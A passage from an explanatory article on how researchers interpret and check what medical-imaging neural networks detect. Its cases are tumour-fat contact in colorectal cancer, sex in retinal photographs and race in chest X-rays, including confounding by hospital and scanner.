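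In 2021, the same year as the study by Wulczyn and colleagues, pathologists in Augsburg described a similar sign that they had noticed without a neural network. In some tumours, cancer cells directly touch fat cells at the invading edge, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two signs in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. Direct contact appeared in 67 per cent of 175 published images of the tumour-adipose feature, including all 25 nearest the centre of the cluster, and in none of 125 comparison images.

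Reitsam and colleagues also examined 138 cancers without direct contact between tumour cells and fat. In 45 of them tumour cells lay near fat, but these patients' survival was not significantly shorter than that of the other 93. Survival may therefore depend on direct contact, although the groups were too small to rule out a weaker effect of proximity. The cluster led Wulczyn and colleagues to the right part of the slide, but the Augsburg pathologists defined the feature more precisely by examining the tissue.

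The evidence linking direct tumour–adipocyte contact to worse survival is now fairly strong. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area*, combined seven groups totalling 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 (interval 1.55–2.01) for death from the cancer. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.53, based on 4,545 patients in five groups. All the studies were retrospective, and Reitsam and Märkl had taken part in several of them. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), which covers more than 4,000 patients, reports that direct contact was more common in tumours that deep learning had rated high risk.

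The cause is still uncertain. Fat cells might feed the tumour, or a tumour that is already aggressive might be more likely to reach fat without causing a reaction in the surrounding tissue. The sign can predict survival in either case, but only the first would give doctors a reason to block the interaction between fat cells and the tumour.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists could not tell men from women by looking at photographs of the retina. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict several risk factors for heart disease, including sex. The AUROC for sex was 0.97 on new photographs.

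Sex was one of the training labels, so the network did not encode an attribute that its labels left out, but nobody had described the visual cue it used. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that most affected the predictions. These highlighted anatomical features such as the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A highlighted vessel might matter for its width, colour or branching, so doctors could not tell from the maps what to look for.

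Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used such maps to form testable hypotheses. They trained their own network to classify sex, studied visualisations of its answers, and proposed 14 ways in which men's and women's retinas might differ. They then measured these features directly in a separate set of photographs and found nine statistically significant differences. When they measured those nine in another set, they replicated five. In men's eyes, the visible vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

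A false hypothesis would pass two independent tests at the 5 per cent level only once in 400 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation for all five. But the five are not separate discoveries, because a retina with more branches will usually also have a greater length of vessel. Optics may also explain part of the difference, since men's eyes are slightly longer on average and a camera with a fixed angle of view captures a larger area of retina in a longer eye. Measuring the length of each eye would show how much.

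Delavari and colleagues also taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance at judging sex, and afterwards they improved significantly. The five features are probably not the only cue. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported that a classifier was less accurate in eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision. This suggests that the fovea also differs between men and women in a way the network could use.

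### Race and the hospital in chest X-rays

Researchers have made less progress on the similar puzzle of how networks detect race in X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' recorded race. The AUROC on chest X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals that had not supplied training images. Radiologists cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray. As with sex in retinal images, race was the training label, and only the cue the networks used was unknown.

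Gichoya and colleagues tested several cues that the networks might have used to predict race. Body mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and patients' diseases predicted it with an AUROC of 0.61. The networks still did well with parts of the image missing, and even after filters had removed so much detail that experts could no longer tell the image was an X-ray. The experiments ruled out some simple explanations but did not identify which cues the networks used.

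The way hospitals take and process chest x-rays partly explains how networks can predict a patient's race from them. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, Lotter (2024) studied two large public collections. Changing technical properties of an image, such as contrast settings and field of view, changed the race that a network predicted. Some technical factors also varied with patients' race in the collections. A network could therefore learn something about race from the procedure without detecting anything in the body. Lotter expects many other factors to contribute.

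A disease classifier can also look much better than it is if its images reveal which hospital they came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, combined X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from one and 1.2 per cent of those from the other. Networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have given an AUROC of 0.86 for pneumonia. A network trained on both collections scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

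A follow-up on hip fractures shows how researchers can test for this. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network that detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. They then chose test images so that patients with and without fractures were alike in recorded characteristics, such as age, and in hospital variables, such as the scanner. The AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance. Someone who interpreted the network before that test might have mistaken a sign of a particular scanner for a new sign of hip fracture. A similar test of Goodfire's fragment-length classifier would match people by how long their blood samples sat before processing and by sequencing batch.

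In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined whether networks trained to detect disease also encode race and use it. The networks' error rates differed between racial groups, but such differences can arise even in a network that ignores race. Suppose a network raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy patients under 60 and 30 per cent of those over 60. Its false alarm rate will be 20 per cent in a group where half the healthy patients are over 60, and 15 per cent in a group where a quarter are. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images to balance characteristics such as age, along with the frequency of disease, the differences between racial groups shrank but did not disappear.

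They also fixed the weights of a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer, in effect a linear probe, to predict race. They concluded that accurate predictions from this layer could not establish whether the network used race to detect disease. To look for a connection, they trained networks to predict disease, sex and race together, and checked whether the directions that separated patients by disease also separated them by race. These comparisons are more informative than a probe alone, but they do not show how a trained network's diagnoses would change if information about race were removed from it.

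Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared many disease classifiers in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* and found that those that encoded demographic attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Methods for reducing the gaps worked on data like the training data but often failed on data from other hospitals. This suggests that some networks do use demographic information as a shortcut, although comparing networks cannot show which step of the computation is responsible.

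### Evidence from outside the models

The cases look different when ranked by what people have confirmed without relying on the original network.

| Finding | Training label | What the label left out | Strongest outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells beside fat | Survival | The feature itself | Pathologists' scores in a new hospital; a closely related sign in thousands of patients |
| Sex in the retina | Sex | The visual cue | Five measured differences that held up in two further sets of photographs |
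| DNA fragment length | Alzheimer's diagnosis | The role of fragment length | A simple classifier tested on 25 people |
| Race in chest X-rays | Recorded race | The visual cue | Effects of image acquisition that explain part of the result |

The tumour feature comes first because people can see it under a microscope and it predicted deaths at a hospital that had no part in finding it. The largest studies examined direct contact, which the Augsburg pathologists defined themselves, so these studies support the biology behind the feature more than the exact boundary of the cluster. Only the researchers who proposed the retinal differences have measured them directly, and the differences indicate something about a patient that doctors can usually learn by asking.

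If the fragment-length result held up, it would matter more to patients than the retinal result, because a cheap blood test for Alzheimer's would be valuable. It ranks below the retinal result because 25 people are too few to show that fragment length works better than methylation, and nobody has ruled out differences in sample collection as the explanation. Predicting race from X-rays ranks last because, although the prediction is accurate and works at several hospitals, nobody has identified a feature of the body that it depends on, and the one cue that researchers have partly confirmed comes from the imaging process.
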